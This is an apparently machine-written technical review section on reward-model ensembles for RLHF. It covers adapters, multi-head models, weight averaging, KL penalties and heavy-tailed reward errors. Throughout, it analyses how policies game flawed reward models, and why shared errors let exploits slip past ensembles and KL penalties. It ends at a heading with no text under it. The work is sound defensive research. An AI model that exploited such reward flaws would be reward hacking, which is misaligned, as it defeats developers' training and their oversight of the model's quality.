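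An easy way to get reward models with separate pretraining is to build them on different families of language model, which other organisations have already pretrained. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, compared ten open reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They scored every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, in one word. The choice of base model accounted for 27 per cent of the variance in how the models' rankings differed. In one pair from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, the Gemma-based model ranked forms of "love" highest, while the Llama-based model ranked forms of "freedom" highest.

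In a controlled experiment, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B with identical data and settings. The Llama model ranked words about achievement higher, and the Gemma model ranked words about relationships higher. The gap was widest early in training, then narrowed and settled about a third of the way through. Mitigating the difference between these two families took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and a model built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after that many.

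Other preferences appear to come mainly from the comparisons. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) examined how adding a short prefix shifts a model's preferences. Before reward training, each base model had its own consistent pattern, but after training the patterns looked alike across families. The two results are compatible if family differences last longest on matters that the comparisons provide little information about, such as whether love outranks freedom. The members of an ensemble drawn from several families would then usefully differ where the data are sparse, but they could still learn the same bias from the annotators. One-word answers also differ greatly from the responses that a policy writes, and a difference in values does not show which member is wrong.

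Direct measurements suggest that reward models from different families still share many of their errors. Afrin and Shihab combined four reward models from three families, two built on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. Measured against a separate Llama-based reward model, the four were equivalent to about 1.5 independent members on responses from each of two small language models. Errors in the Llama-based model could bias that estimate in either direction. Every pair that Afrin and Shihab tested consisted of two DeBERTa models, so they draw no conclusion about whether mixing families helped.

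A second experiment used school mathematics problems with checkable answers, so it did not need a learned judge. Five reward models from the same three families chose among 32 attempts at each of 120 problems. Choosing by the mean score of all five gave a correct answer 10 per cent of the time, 2.8 percentage points more than single models managed on average (95 per cent interval 0.3 to 5.8). No other combining rule did measurably better than the mean. The success rates were low partly because the language model produced a correct attempt for only 41 per cent of the problems.

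Results for language models used as judges are similar. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two judges trained from the same Qwen model with different seeds had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. But choosing judges from different model families did not reliably reduce the correlation, and *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found no reduction from doing so. A developer should therefore measure how much the members' errors overlap rather than infer it from who made the base models.

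### Different data and deliberate differences

Training each member on different comparisons takes less compute than pretraining each one separately, but each member then learns from less data. Suppose that the error from limited data has a variance inversely proportional to the number of comparisons. Splitting the data among five members multiplies that variance by five in each member, and averaging divides it by five again, so the mean is no better than one model trained on all the data. However, members trained on the same sample share the errors that come from its quirks, while members trained on separate samples make different errors and therefore disagree. Splitting the data thus improves a disagreement penalty in this simple model.

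Training reward models on separate data also doesn't remove the errors they share from pretraining. In 2022, Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate halves of the data, then used one to train a policy and the other to check it. Eisenstein and colleagues note that both came from base models with the same pretraining data, so the check may have understated the amount of reward hacking.

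Members that start out identical can still become different if their training continues separately. One example comes from *self-rewarding* reinforcement learning, in which models supply the reward for their own training. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) trained several copies of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model independently on different shards of the data. A measure of the difference in meaning between their solutions rose from 0.026 to 0.087 in the first fifth of training, then stayed at about that level.

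Ensemble members can also be chosen for the way they disagree. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) fitted eight reward models, all starting from Llama-3-8B, so that the share of them preferring a response would match the share of annotators who preferred it. If 30 per cent of people chose the shorter answer, about 30 per cent of the ensemble's weight should favour it. The eight fitted these vote shares better than any single reward model could, and they ranked new responses in distinctly different ways. But their disagreement represents differences in people's tastes, so a member that dissents is not necessarily wrong. Penalising that disagreement would steer the policy away from answers that divide people, even if no reward model had overrated them.

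## Cheaper substitutes for separate reward models

Separately pretrained members differ most, but each one needs its own pretraining run. Even a fine-tuning ensemble takes a lot of memory and compute to use. At two bytes per parameter, five reward models of 7 billion parameters take up about 70 gigabytes, compared with 14 for one, and PPO has to keep them in memory alongside the policy and the reference policy. All five must also score every response the policy generates. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, argue that these requirements make ensembles incompatible with the trend towards larger reward models. They limited their own ensembles to two members to save compute.

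The cheaper methods differ in how much the members share, and in whether they still give a measure of uncertainty.

| Method | What the members share | What differs | Passes through the language model per response | Measure of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning ensemble | Starting point | All parameters | J | Yes |
| Several heads | The whole language model | Reward heads | 1 | Yes |
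| Bayesian last layer | (One model only) | Nothing | 1 | Yes, from a formula |
| Low-rank adapters | Original weights | A small change to each layer | J | Yes |
| Weight averaging | Starting point | All parameters, until merging | 1 | No |

### Several heads on one language model

An ensemble of J reward heads can share one language model, called the backbone. The backbone outputs a vector z for each response, and every head computes its score from z, so a single pass gives all J scores. If z has 4,096 entries, each extra linear head adds only about 4,096 parameters.

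Averaging the scores of linear heads is equivalent to using a single linear head, so it achieves nothing that one head could not. If member j's score is w_j·z, the mean score is w̄·z, where w̄ is the average of the heads' weights. Any protection has to come from taking the minimum or median score, or from penalising disagreement between heads.

Linear heads on a frozen backbone also tend to differ little. The Bradley-Terry loss is convex in a linear head's weights, so different seeds cannot lead to separate local minima with different errors. Heads trained for long enough on the same comparisons end up agreeing wherever those comparisons determine the difference in reward between responses.

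The head ensemble in *RewardUQ* keeps some differences alive with a penalty that pulls each head towards its own random starting weights. Take a single weight, and suppose that the preference loss is lowest at θ* and has curvature h there. If the pull has strength k and the starting value is θ₀, the trained weight is

θ = (hθ* + kθ₀)/(h + k)

The heads have the same θ* but different θ₀, so training multiplies their initial spread by k/(h + k). If the comparisons contain no information about a feature, h is zero and the heads keep their full spread on it. If h = 9k, they keep a tenth. The heads therefore disagree most about responses with features that the comparisons did not cover, which is what a disagreement penalty needs. (The heads in *RewardUQ* are small neural networks, for which the formula is only an approximation.)

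Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, trained the backbone together with the heads. They put three linear heads on a 1.3-billion-parameter model from Meta's OPT family and used the lowest of the three scores as the reward. The policy was the same size, and a 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model acted as the gold reward model. Under PPO with a single reward model, gold reward rose and then fell. The three-headed model did better, and reached about the same gold reward as taking the minimum over three separate reward models. The shared model needed one training pass over the comparisons, while each separate model had three.

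This evidence is encouraging but thin. It comes from one dataset and three seeds, and the full ensemble may not have been at its best. Ahmed and colleagues stopped at three members because, they write, Coste and colleagues had found no gain from a fourth or fifth, but that earlier study had found that four members did noticeably better than three.

### A variance from one head

A Bayesian last layer replaces the several heads with one head and a calculation of how uncertain its weights are. In the version that *RewardUQ* tests, each weight of a linear head has a normal prior distribution with mean zero and variance 1/k. After training, a normal distribution centred on the trained weights approximates the range of weights that fit the comparisons. This is a Laplace approximation, and its covariance is the inverse of the matrix

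H = Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + k·I

where the sum runs over the training comparisons, z⁺ belongs to the preferred response and z⁻ to the rejected one. The standard deviation of a new response's score is then

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z)

With only one feature, the sum is the total squared difference S between the paired responses, and u becomes |z|/√(S + k). If k = 1, u is |z| when the paired responses never differed in that feature and |z|/10 when S is 99. This is much like the behaviour of the heads above, but without the sampling error of a variance estimated from five scores.

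The full formula gives each comparison a weight, because a comparison whose outcome the model could already predict adds little information. The weight is never more than a quarter. *RewardUQ* follows earlier work on choosing comparisons for people to label and leaves the weights out, because they would need recalculating after every new label. Omitting them overstates how much the head has learned from each comparison by a factor of at least four, though rescaling u corrects part of the error.

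A more awkward problem is that H contains only differences between responses to the same prompt. It therefore does not reduce the prior uncertainty about whatever z has in common across those responses, so u partly measures uncertainty about the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores. The calculation also treats z as fixed, so it misses any difference between responses that z does not represent.

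Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) used a lightweight uncertainty estimate of this general kind to make the reward pessimistic. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) objects that the theory behind such an estimate requires the network to behave almost like a linear model, which is a restrictive assumption for a fully fine-tuned reward model.

### Adapters trained to differ

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets ensemble members differ in every layer without requiring a full copy of the model for each. It freezes each of the model's weight matrices W and adds a trainable product BA, where A has r rows and B has r columns. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and r = 8, each member trains 65,536 new parameters instead of the 16.8 million in W. The members share W, which saves most of the memory. But each member still needs its own pass through the model, because its first adapter changes the inputs to every later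 layer.

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, trained ensembles of five adapters, which amounted to 4.53 per cent of the parameters of a small OPT model and 1.25 per cent of those of Llama2-7B. Ordinary adapters estimated uncertainty poorly, probably because they were too alike, so Zhai and colleagues added a term to the training objective to reward differences between them.

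The term stacks the five A matrices into one and divides its nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) by its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). If each A has r equal singular values, the ratio is √r when all five are identical and √(5r) when they share no directions. Raising the ratio makes the adapters respond to different directions in their inputs, and dividing by the Frobenius norm prevents training from raising it just by making the weights larger.

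But different directions do not necessarily produce different mistakes. Random starting values already make the rows of A nearly perpendicular when there are far fewer rows than columns, so the term mainly keeps them that way during training. The preference loss applies only to the members' mean score, so training does not penalise errors that cancel out between members. Some of the members' disagreement may therefore have little to do with how well the data cover a response.

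On Llama2-7B, held-out accuracy was 68.5 per cent for one fully fine-tuned reward model, 71.0 per cent for five ordinary adapters and 72.0 per cent for five diverse ones. On the small OPT model, the figures were 69.4, 69.7 and 69.7 per cent. Zhai and colleagues also report calibration errors (the average gap between the predicted probability of a preference and how often that prediction is right) that are all between 0.48 and 0.52, which is implausibly large. A model that was right 70 per cent of the time and always gave its prediction a probability of 1 would have an error of only 0.3. The reported errors probably result from how the paper rescales and groups the scores, and they are little use for judging the absolute quality of the predictions.

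The diversity term helped most clearly during policy training. Disagreement among ordinary adapters rose sharply over the first 50 nats of KL divergence and after that barely distinguished good responses from over-optimised ones, whereas disagreement among diverse adapters rose gradually throughout.

Even so, a policy trained on the mean of the diverse adapters' scores over-optimised badly. When Zhai and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the standard deviation, with a KL penalty also in place, the gold score on Reddit summaries, averaged over four seeds, no longer declined. The proxy score ended lower than without this uncertainty penalty, but the gold score was higher. They warn that the uncertainty penalty may be too large for good responses that differ only slightly from the training data.

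They also report higher gold scores than ordinary RLHF on both summaries and a question-answering task. But the ordinary RLHF baseline used a single reward model, so the result does not show that five adapters are as good as five full models. The gold model for question answering is also a weak standard, with 3 billion parameters against the proxy's 7 billion, though it was trained on more data.

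*UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which adapter ensembles were more effective against reward hacking than ensembles of linear heads, as one would expect if differences in the backbone matter. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that adapters and weight averaging are forms of fine-tuning ensemble that use fewer computing resources. The same is true of linear heads, and neither heads nor adapters reproduce the differences that come from separate pretraining.

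### Calibration and over-optimisation

*RewardUQ* compares four of these methods on equal terms: neural-network heads, adapters, a Bayesian linear head, and dropout. The dropout method takes its score from a policy trained by direct preference optimisation. It switches off random parts of z several times and measures how much the score changes. The base models came from the Qwen 3 family, and some had already been trained as reward models on 26 million comparisons. Training used three preference datasets, and testing used RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models.

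Each method gives a score and an interval around it. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses do not overlap. The main measure combines confidence with accuracy:

C_T/(T + 0.2F) − C_F/(F + 0.2T)

Here T and F are the numbers of right and wrong predictions, and C_T and C_F are how many of each are confident. A model scores 0.37 if it gets 80 out of 100 comparisons right, 40 of them confidently, and is confidently wrong on 4.

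The Bayesian head scored highest in most settings but trailed the neural-network heads on one of the three datasets. The choice of base model affected results more than the choice of method. Heads on a frozen backbone did well when that backbone had already learned to judge responses, but did worse than adapters and dropout when it was a general-purpose language model. Gains shrank as models got larger, apparently because larger models were more often overconfident. The adapters and dropout were tested only on models of up to 4 billion parameters because of how much compute they need, whereas the base models for the other methods went up to 32 billion.

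The methods were similarly calibrated, all with errors below 0.1 for the predicted probabilities and below 0.01 for the bounds. This is partly because the study discarded settings that were too poorly calibrated on validation data before choosing among the rest. The test of the bounds is also easy to pass with wide intervals, since an interval from 0 to 100 per cent would have no error.

*RewardUQ* trained no policies against these reward models, so it does not show that better calibration reduces over-optimisation. The two may not be closely linked, because calibration on a benchmark measures how well a model's probabilities match its accuracy on that benchmark's responses, while over-optimisation depends on responses the policy has yet to discover. The small OPT model of Zhai and colleagues had nearly the same calibration error with and without the diversity term. Ahmed and colleagues found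 that taking the minimum of their three heads gave miscalibrated probabilities, although the minimum was what protected the policy.

### Merging the members into one model

Weight averaging trains separate reward models, then averages their parameters into one model and discards the originals. Ramé and colleagues call the method WARM, for weight averaged reward models. Training still takes as much compute as it does for a fine-tuning ensemble, but the merged model takes no more memory or time during PPO than a single reward model.

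Swapping two hidden units in a neural network, along with their connections, leaves its output unchanged. Two networks trained from scratch can therefore store the same skill in different places, and averaging their weights mixes unrelated parts. Models that start from the same pretrained network tend to keep their parts in corresponding places. Ramé and colleagues found that mixing the weights of two such reward models produced a model at least as accurate as the same mixture of their individual accuracies, a property known as linear mode connectivity. According to earlier work that they cite, this property fails for networks trained from scratch, even with the same random starting values. Weight averaging therefore cannot combine separately pretrained members.

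The members must differ enough to be worth merging but not so much that merging fails. Ramé and colleagues varied the order of the data, the learning rate and the amount of dropout. In some runs they also started the members from different checkpoints of the same supervised fine-tuning run. All the members started with the same reward head, which the researchers had first trained with the rest of the network frozen.

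When the members' parameters are close together, merging is nearly the same as averaging scores. Let φ̄ be the average of the members' parameters and let φ_j = φ̄ + δ_j, so that the deviations δ_j add up to zero. To first order, member j's score for a given response is

r(φ_j) ≈ r(φ̄) + δ_j·∇r(φ̄)

Averaging over the members makes the last term zero, leaving r(φ̄), the merged model's score. The remaining difference between the average score and the merged model's score depends on the squares of the deviations. On 92,000 comparisons of summaries unlike those in training, merging the models was indeed almost exactly as accurate as averaging their scores.

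### Memorised label noise

When Ramé and colleagues swapped 25 per cent of the training labels, the merged model reproduced fewer of the swapped labels than the ensemble did. It was also slightly less accurate on the clean training comparisons but more accurate on unfamiliar ones.

Their explanation uses a model with two layers, one that detects features and one that converts them into a score. A training run learns feature j with probability p_j, in which case both layers include it. An ensemble averages the finished scores, so over many runs the feature counts with weight p_j. Merging averages each layer separately and then multiplies the results, which gives

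p_j × p_j = p_j²

A feature that every run learns keeps its full weight in both the ensemble and the merged model, but one that only a fifth of the runs learn has weight 0.2 in the ensemble and 0.04 in the merged model. Memorising a wrong label often depends on accidental details that differ from run to run, so merging suppresses it. Merging also suppresses a useful feature that few runs find, and leaves unchanged a preference for length that all the runs learn, as Ramé and colleagues acknowledge. The two-layer model is very simple, and its members differ far more than the first-order argument allows, but it fits the pattern in the experiment.

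### How much merging helped

Ramé and colleagues tested the method by training policies to summarise Reddit posts. They used small reward models and a somewhat larger policy, all from Google's PaLM family. A large PaLM model labelled the training comparisons and later judged the policies. They trained the policies with a reinforcement-learning algorithm similar to PPO but simpler. The policy trained against six merged reward models won 79.4 per cent of comparisons with a policy trained against the best single reward model, and 99.8 per cent of comparisons with the original supervised model.

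The same labeller supplied the training labels and judged the results, so the evaluation counted any bias it had as quality. The 79.4 per cent also measures the gain over a single reward model, not over an ensemble of six. The only direct comparison with an ensemble used two members on each side. In that comparison, the policy trained with the merged pair earned clearly higher rewards from a separate control model, while the policy trained with the ensemble began reward hacking early. The gap is larger than the two methods' nearly identical accuracies would suggest, but two members are too few to say whether it would persist with five.

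Merging more models delayed the fall in control reward but did not prevent it. Merging ten models instead of six delayed the fall further without raising the peak, perhaps because the four added models were the least accurate of the ten. In best-of-n sampling, the second most accurate reward model did better than the most accurate one on one set of summaries, so accuracy again did not reliably identify the best single model.

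A merged model gives only one score per response, so it can't be used with rules that take the minimum of several scores or subtract their variance. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that the plain mean often did as well as more complicated rules in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. That reply is reasonable for ordinary best-of-n but weaker for heavy optimisation against noisy reward models. In that setting, Coste and colleagues found conservative rules most useful, and Zhai and colleagues' diverse adapters failed until the reward accounted for their disagreement.

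### Use in released models

At least one large developer, Google, has used weight-averaged reward models in a released product. In its 2025 technical report on Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models, Google lists weight-averaged reward models trained on human feedback among the rewards for reinforcement learning, alongside feedback from running code and checks of mathematical answers. Google does not say how many reward models it merged or how they differed, and does not compare the merged models with a single reward model, so outsiders cannot tell how much the merging contributed.

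## How ensembles work together with the KL penalty

Developers usually combine an ensemble with a KL penalty, which discourages any departure from the reference policy, whether or not the new responses are better. The ensemble itself discourages only responses that at least one member scores low, and leaves the policy free to move towards responses that all members score highly.

### One exploit, two members

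The optimal policy under a KL penalty is proportional to π_ref(y|x)·e^(r(x,y)/β). Suppose a developer trains one policy to that optimum against each of J members. Multiplying the J policies together and taking the J-th root gives

(π_1·π_2·…·π_J)^(1/J) ∝ π_ref·e^((r_1 + … + r_J)/(Jβ))

The exponent on the right contains the mean score, so training against the mean gives the normalised geometric mean of the policies that the members would produce separately. Between two responses, the log-odds under the resulting policy are the average of the log-odds under those separate policies. A member with an extreme score therefore has more influence than it would if the developer picked one of the J policies at random for each response.

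In a simple example, a prompt has two possible responses, one sound and one an exploit, and the reference policy produces them equally often. Both members of a two-model ensemble score the sound response 1. One member wrongly scores the exploit 4, while the other scores it 0. The table shows how often the optimal policy produces the exploit.

| Reward | β = 1 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fooled member alone | 0.95 | 0.68 |
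| Mean | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Minimum | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Any of these, if both members score the exploit 4 | 0.95 | 0.68 |

A larger β pulls the exploit's share towards one half, its value under the reference policy. This limits the damage when the reward favours the exploit, but no value of β can bring the share below one half. Taking the minimum reward across the ensemble does reduce it further, to 0.27, and a larger β then undoes part of that correction, raising the share to 0.44.

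The last row would be the same if the second response were a real improvement that both members had scored correctly. Raising β from 1 to 4 would then cut the probability of the better response from 95 to 68 per cent, because the KL penalty does not take the members' scores into account.

At β = 1, the policies trained on the ensemble's mean and minimum rewards both have a KL divergence of 0.11 nats from the reference policy, but they moved in opposite directions. In this example, the KL divergence does not distinguish the policy that improved from the one that got worse.

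The choice of rule also matters less as β grows. Hahami and colleagues conclude that the mean is close to optimal under a heavy KL penalty, because every other rule converges to it. Their argument relies on tying the disagreement penalty to β through λ = 1/(2β). When the rules are fixed, as in the table, the policies still converge because they all stay near the reference.

### What each defence changes

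Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty using a policy and a reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. Changing the penalty coefficient did not measurably change the gold reward at a given KL divergence from the initial policy. A penalty made the gold reward settle sooner, much as stopping the run early would have done.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence and widened the gap between proxy and gold reward, so they left it out of all their other PPO runs. They caution that this result may be sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent version. This limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, and they could not explain why.

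If the KL penalty works like early stopping, it affects where the policy ends up on the curve of gold reward against KL divergence, without changing the curve. An ensemble can raise the curve, so that the policy reaches a higher gold reward at the same KL divergence.

The normal model from the section on averaging shows by how much in a benign case. Let true quality have variance 1 under the reference policy, and let the averaged error be independent of it, with variance v. Weighting a normal distribution by e^(r/β) shifts its mean by its variance divided by β, so true quality rises by 1/β and the error by v/β. The KL divergence comes to (1 + v)/(2β²). At a divergence of K nats, the gain in true quality is therefore

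√(2K/(1 + v))

With K = 8 and v = 1, a single reward model gains 2.83. Five members gain 3.16 if their errors have a correlation of 0.5 and 3.65 if their errors are uncorrelated, while a perfect reward would gain 4. If the developer fixes β instead, the gain in quality is 1/β however noisy the reward is, and the ensemble's advantage is that it reaches the same quality at a smaller KL divergence. A comparison that looks only at final quality for a given β could miss the improvement altogether. (In this model over-optimisation never sets in, so it describes the rising part of the curve at best.)

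### A twentyfold smaller coefficient

Coste and colleagues ran PPO with noisy labels at several values of the KL coefficient β. With a single reward model, eliminating over-optimisation required a β of 0.2, which considerably lowered the final gold score. With an ensemble, using either the minimum reward or the variance penalty, a β of 0.01 was enough and did not noticeably lower the score. If the policy has raised a response's log-probability by 50 nats, the KL penalty subtracts 10 points of reward at 0.2 and half a point at 0.01.

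At every coefficient tested, the conservative rules matched or beat the average single model, and their advantage was largest when the coefficient was small. In the table above, the differences between the rules also shrink as β increases. Adding the penalty of 0.01 slightly reduced the disagreement among ensemble members at the end of training.

The factor of twenty compares the coefficients needed to stop the decline, which may not be the ones that give the best policy. When Coste and colleagues picked the coefficient with the highest final gold score for each method, the single models also did best at 0.01, with both clean and noisy labels. A developer who only wanted the best final policy would therefore have accepted some decline rather than use 0.2 for a single model. The mean did best at 0.1 with noisy labels, which fits the idea that it needs a stronger KL penalty than the conservative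 rules do, but by the same reasoning a single model should have needed a penalty at least as strong. The headline comparison averaged three PPO seeds. The other runs used only one, so small differences between coefficients may be noise.

### Two ways to trace the curve

Eisenstein and colleagues also found that ensembles and a KL penalty complement each other. Policies trained against their pretraining ensembles earned more reward at a given KL divergence than those trained against fine-tuning ensembles or single reward models. In evaluations with the prompted PaLM 2 model, they won at least as often as the others, at a lower divergence. But some policies still over-optimised, and evaluation with PaLM 2 revealed more cases than evaluation with T5.

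Coste and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the KL divergence throughout each training run. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for each value of β, for a fixed number of steps that brought it roughly to convergence, and plotted only the finished policies.

A fully converged policy earns the highest proxy reward possible at its KL divergence. If another policy at the same divergence earned more, it would also do better on the penalised objective, and the first policy would not be optimal. This is not guaranteed before convergence. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that longer training might find a policy with the same divergence and a higher reward, so a curve traced during training can reflect the speed of the optimiser as well as the quality of the reward.

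Either kind of curve can show higher true quality, because a half-trained policy has exploited less of both what the reward model gets right and what it gets wrong. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the penalised runs gained more proxy reward than the unpenalised runs at the same divergence, but no more gold reward. Curves from converged policies are therefore probably the harder test of an ensemble, which may partly explain why Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic than Coste and colleagues.

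KL distances are hard to compare between papers. Coste and colleagues estimated the KL divergence as the average of half the squared log-ratio, because the plain log-ratio gives noisy estimates that can be negative. The two measures agree when the policies are close, but not when they are far apart. If the log-ratio of a whole response is always 10, the divergence is 10 nats, while the squared version gives 50.

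The studies also differ in whether the reference policy wrote the responses in the reward model's training data. In Coste and colleagues' simulation, the policy wrote the responses that the gold model compared, so staying close to the reference also meant staying close to the data. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments with assistant replies, a 52-billion-parameter model wrote the responses and the policy was a small PaLM 2 model, so keeping the policy near its starting point does not keep it near text on which the reward model is accurate. The second situation is probably more common, since developers often train on preference data that someone else collected.

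### When a small divergence gives no protection

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask whether a KL penalty can make a faulty reward safe to optimise. They write the reward as true quality plus an error, and the answer depends on how often the error is extremely large.

An error X is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential, so that

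e^(st)·P(X > t) → ∞ as t grows, for every s > 0

A power law such as P(X > t) = t^(−3) is heavy-tailed. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

If the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target M and any ε there is a policy whose average reward is above M and whose KL divergence is below ε. To construct one, take all responses that score above t and raise their combined probability to c/t, leaving the relative probabilities of the others alone. Those responses contribute at least c to the average reward, because each scores more than t. The KL divergence is at most

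(c/t)·log[(c/t)/P(X > t)]

apart from a term that vanishes. For a heavy tail, −log P(X > t) grows more slowly than t does, so the product goes to zero as t increases.

Suppose the error follows the power law above and the policy gains 10 points of average reward. If t is 1,000, the policy gives a greatly overrated response 1 per cent of the time, and the divergence is 0.15 nats. If t is 1,000,000, it does so once in 100,000 responses, and the divergence is 0.0003 nats. With an exponential tail, the same gain requires a divergence of about 10 nats, however large t is.

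Kwa and colleagues extend this to language models with little difficulty. A language model adds one token at a time to its own text, and the reward depends only on the finished response, so for any distribution over responses there is a policy that produces it.

Such a policy is useless but not destructive. Almost all of its responses are ordinary ones from the reference policy, and if true quality is light-tailed, a divergence near zero keeps average quality near its starting value. The catastrophe in the title is that the policy earns an enormous reward without improving. Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result without the KL divergence, for picking responses that score above a threshold, which resembles best-of-n. If the error is independent of quality and its tail is sufficiently heavier, raising the threshold eventually selects for error alone, and the chosen responses have only average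 quality.

The picture reverses if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Since

e^((q + X)/β) = e^(q/β)·e^(X/β)

the optimal policy reweights quality exactly as if the reward had contained no error, so quality keeps rising as β falls.

To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. Scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens looked roughly normal for the smaller model and ambiguous for the larger one. On 16,000 responses written by a Llama chat model, the larger model's scores looked light-tailed. A gradient-based search then found a string that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. A policy that produced this string 1 per cent of the time would be more than 13 nats from the reference and would gain about 0.02 points.

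This is only partly reassuring, because a sample of 16,000 contains little information about events rarer than one in 16,000, the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, and the tests measured the tail of the reward, not of the error. However, training may fail to find the policies in the proof, because PPO would hardly ever sample a response with a probability of one in a billion. Kwa and colleagues think the divergence is more likely to grow than to shrink to zero under an ordinary KL penalty. They worry more about implementations that adjust β to hold the divergence at a target, because a policy that cannot diverge further can still gain reward by making its rare hacks more extreme.

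Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall in spite of all this, which independent, light-tailed errors would not cause. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors depend on quality. They give an example in which quality is normal with variance 1 and the errors are also normal, with variance 4, but occur only on responses of middling quality, between −1 and 1. Selecting for extreme scores then means selecting responses from that range, since only they can have a large error, and quality can't rise above 1 however high the scores go. (The paper gives the limit as 0. It should be 1, because among responses in that range, the better ones reach an extreme score more easily.)

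### What an ensemble does to a heavy tail

The following argument extends a result of Kwa and colleagues to ensembles, which their paper does not discuss. Suppose each of the ensemble's J members has an independent error that exceeds t with probability t^(−m), for t above 1 and some m above 1.

The mean error exceeds t when the sum of the errors exceeds Jt. With power laws, the likeliest way for this to happen is that a single error is huge and the rest are ordinary. Any of the J members can supply the huge one, so the probability is about

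J·(Jt)^(−m) = J^(1−m)·t^(−m)

Averaging makes extreme errors rarer by a constant factor (25 for five members and m = 3), but it does not change the tail exponent m.

The minimum exceeds t only if every member's error does, which has probability t^(−mJ). For five members, the exponent rises from 3 to 15. The tail is still a power law, and the theorem covers every power law with a finite mean. The table gives the KL divergence needed to gain at least 10 points of worthless reward.

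| Reward | Chance of an error above t | t = 1,000 | t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member | t^(−3) | 0.15 nats | 0.00029 nats |
| Mean of five | t^(−3)/25 | 0.18 nats | 0.00032 nats |
| Minimum of five | t^(−15) | 0.98 nats | 0.0019 nats |
| Either rule, if the members share the whole error | t^(−3) | 0.15 nats | 0.00029 nats |

In practice, the minimum protects much better than the KL column suggests. At t = 1,000, one response in a billion fools a single member, but only one in 10^45 fools all five, which is too rare for any optimiser to find by sampling. The mean gives hardly any protection, since one response in 25 billion fools it, and that is only slightly harder to find than one in a billion.

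Now suppose each member's error is the sum of a heavy-tailed part C, shared by all members, and a light-tailed part u_j of its own. The mean error is C plus the average of the u_j, and the minimum is C plus the smallest u_j. Both include C, so at large t both have essentially the same tail as C. Text that earns an absurd score because of something all the members learned in pretraining would earn as much reward from fifty members as from one. Capping the reward would remove the tail, shared or not, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out the catastrophe. They add that a cap can misrepresent the goal if the true reward is heavy-tailed, as it is for a trading agent whose profits come from a few large gains.

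### Charging more for uncertain departures

One could also combine the two defences in a single term, by making the KL penalty larger where the members disagree. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* does this by giving PPO the reward

r(x,y) − β·σ²(x,y)·log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

where r is the members' mean score and σ² is the variance of their scores, and the experiments set β to 1. The paper gives the optimal policy as proportional to π_ref·e^(r/(βσ²)). But that expression changes if every score on a prompt rises by the same constant, which should make no difference. Maximising the objective with the constraint that probabilities add up to one gives

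π = π_ref·exp[(r − c)/(βσ²) − 1]

with c the same for all responses to a prompt. A constant added to the scores is also added to c, and cancels.

In the earlier example with β = 1, the members agree on the sound response, so its variance is zero and the policy can produce it more often without a KL penalty. The exploit has a mean score of 2 and a variance of 4, and the policy produces it with probability 0.24. That probability was 0.73 when the policy optimised the mean score with an ordinary KL penalty, so the method works very well in this example.

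Weighting the KL penalty by the ensemble's variance works very badly if both members score the exploit 4. The variance is then zero for both responses, the penalty disappears, and the policy produces the exploit every time, compared with 95 per cent of the time under an ordinary penalty. Real members never agree exactly, so some penalty would remain, but it would be weakest wherever they share an error. An ordinary KL penalty still applies when all the members are wrong, so a developer who uses variance weighting should probably keep an ordinary penalty as well.

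The experiments compared 80 policies trained this way with 80 trained by ordinary PPO, for each of seven combinations of policy and reward. Only one combination used a reward-model ensemble. It trained GPT-2 with the ten reward heads described earlier, and a Llama-based reward model supplied the true reward. The average true reward did not differ significantly between the two methods (0.34 and 0.31), but its variance across policies fell from 0.076 to 0.012. The estimated risk that a policy would do worse than the reference fell from 29 to 5 per cent. In the other six combinations, a prompted language model gave an interval instead of a score. The variance between policies fell by a factor of 2.5 to 9, and the average again did not change significantly.

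More predictable results are useful because a developer usually trains one policy, not eighty. It is less clear that the variance weighting produced them. The ordinary runs had a KL coefficient of 1, which the new method replaced with σ². For an interval 20 points wide on the 100-point scale, σ² is 33, so the policy faced a far stronger penalty overall, and any stronger penalty would tend to keep the policies closer together. The paper lacks a baseline of ordinary PPO with β raised to match. When the scale shrank from 100 points to 10, the ratio of the variances fell from 4.5 to 1.8. The paper attributes this to less variation in σ² between responses, but a shorter scale also makes every σ² smaller, which weakens the penalty.

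### A claim that caution backfires

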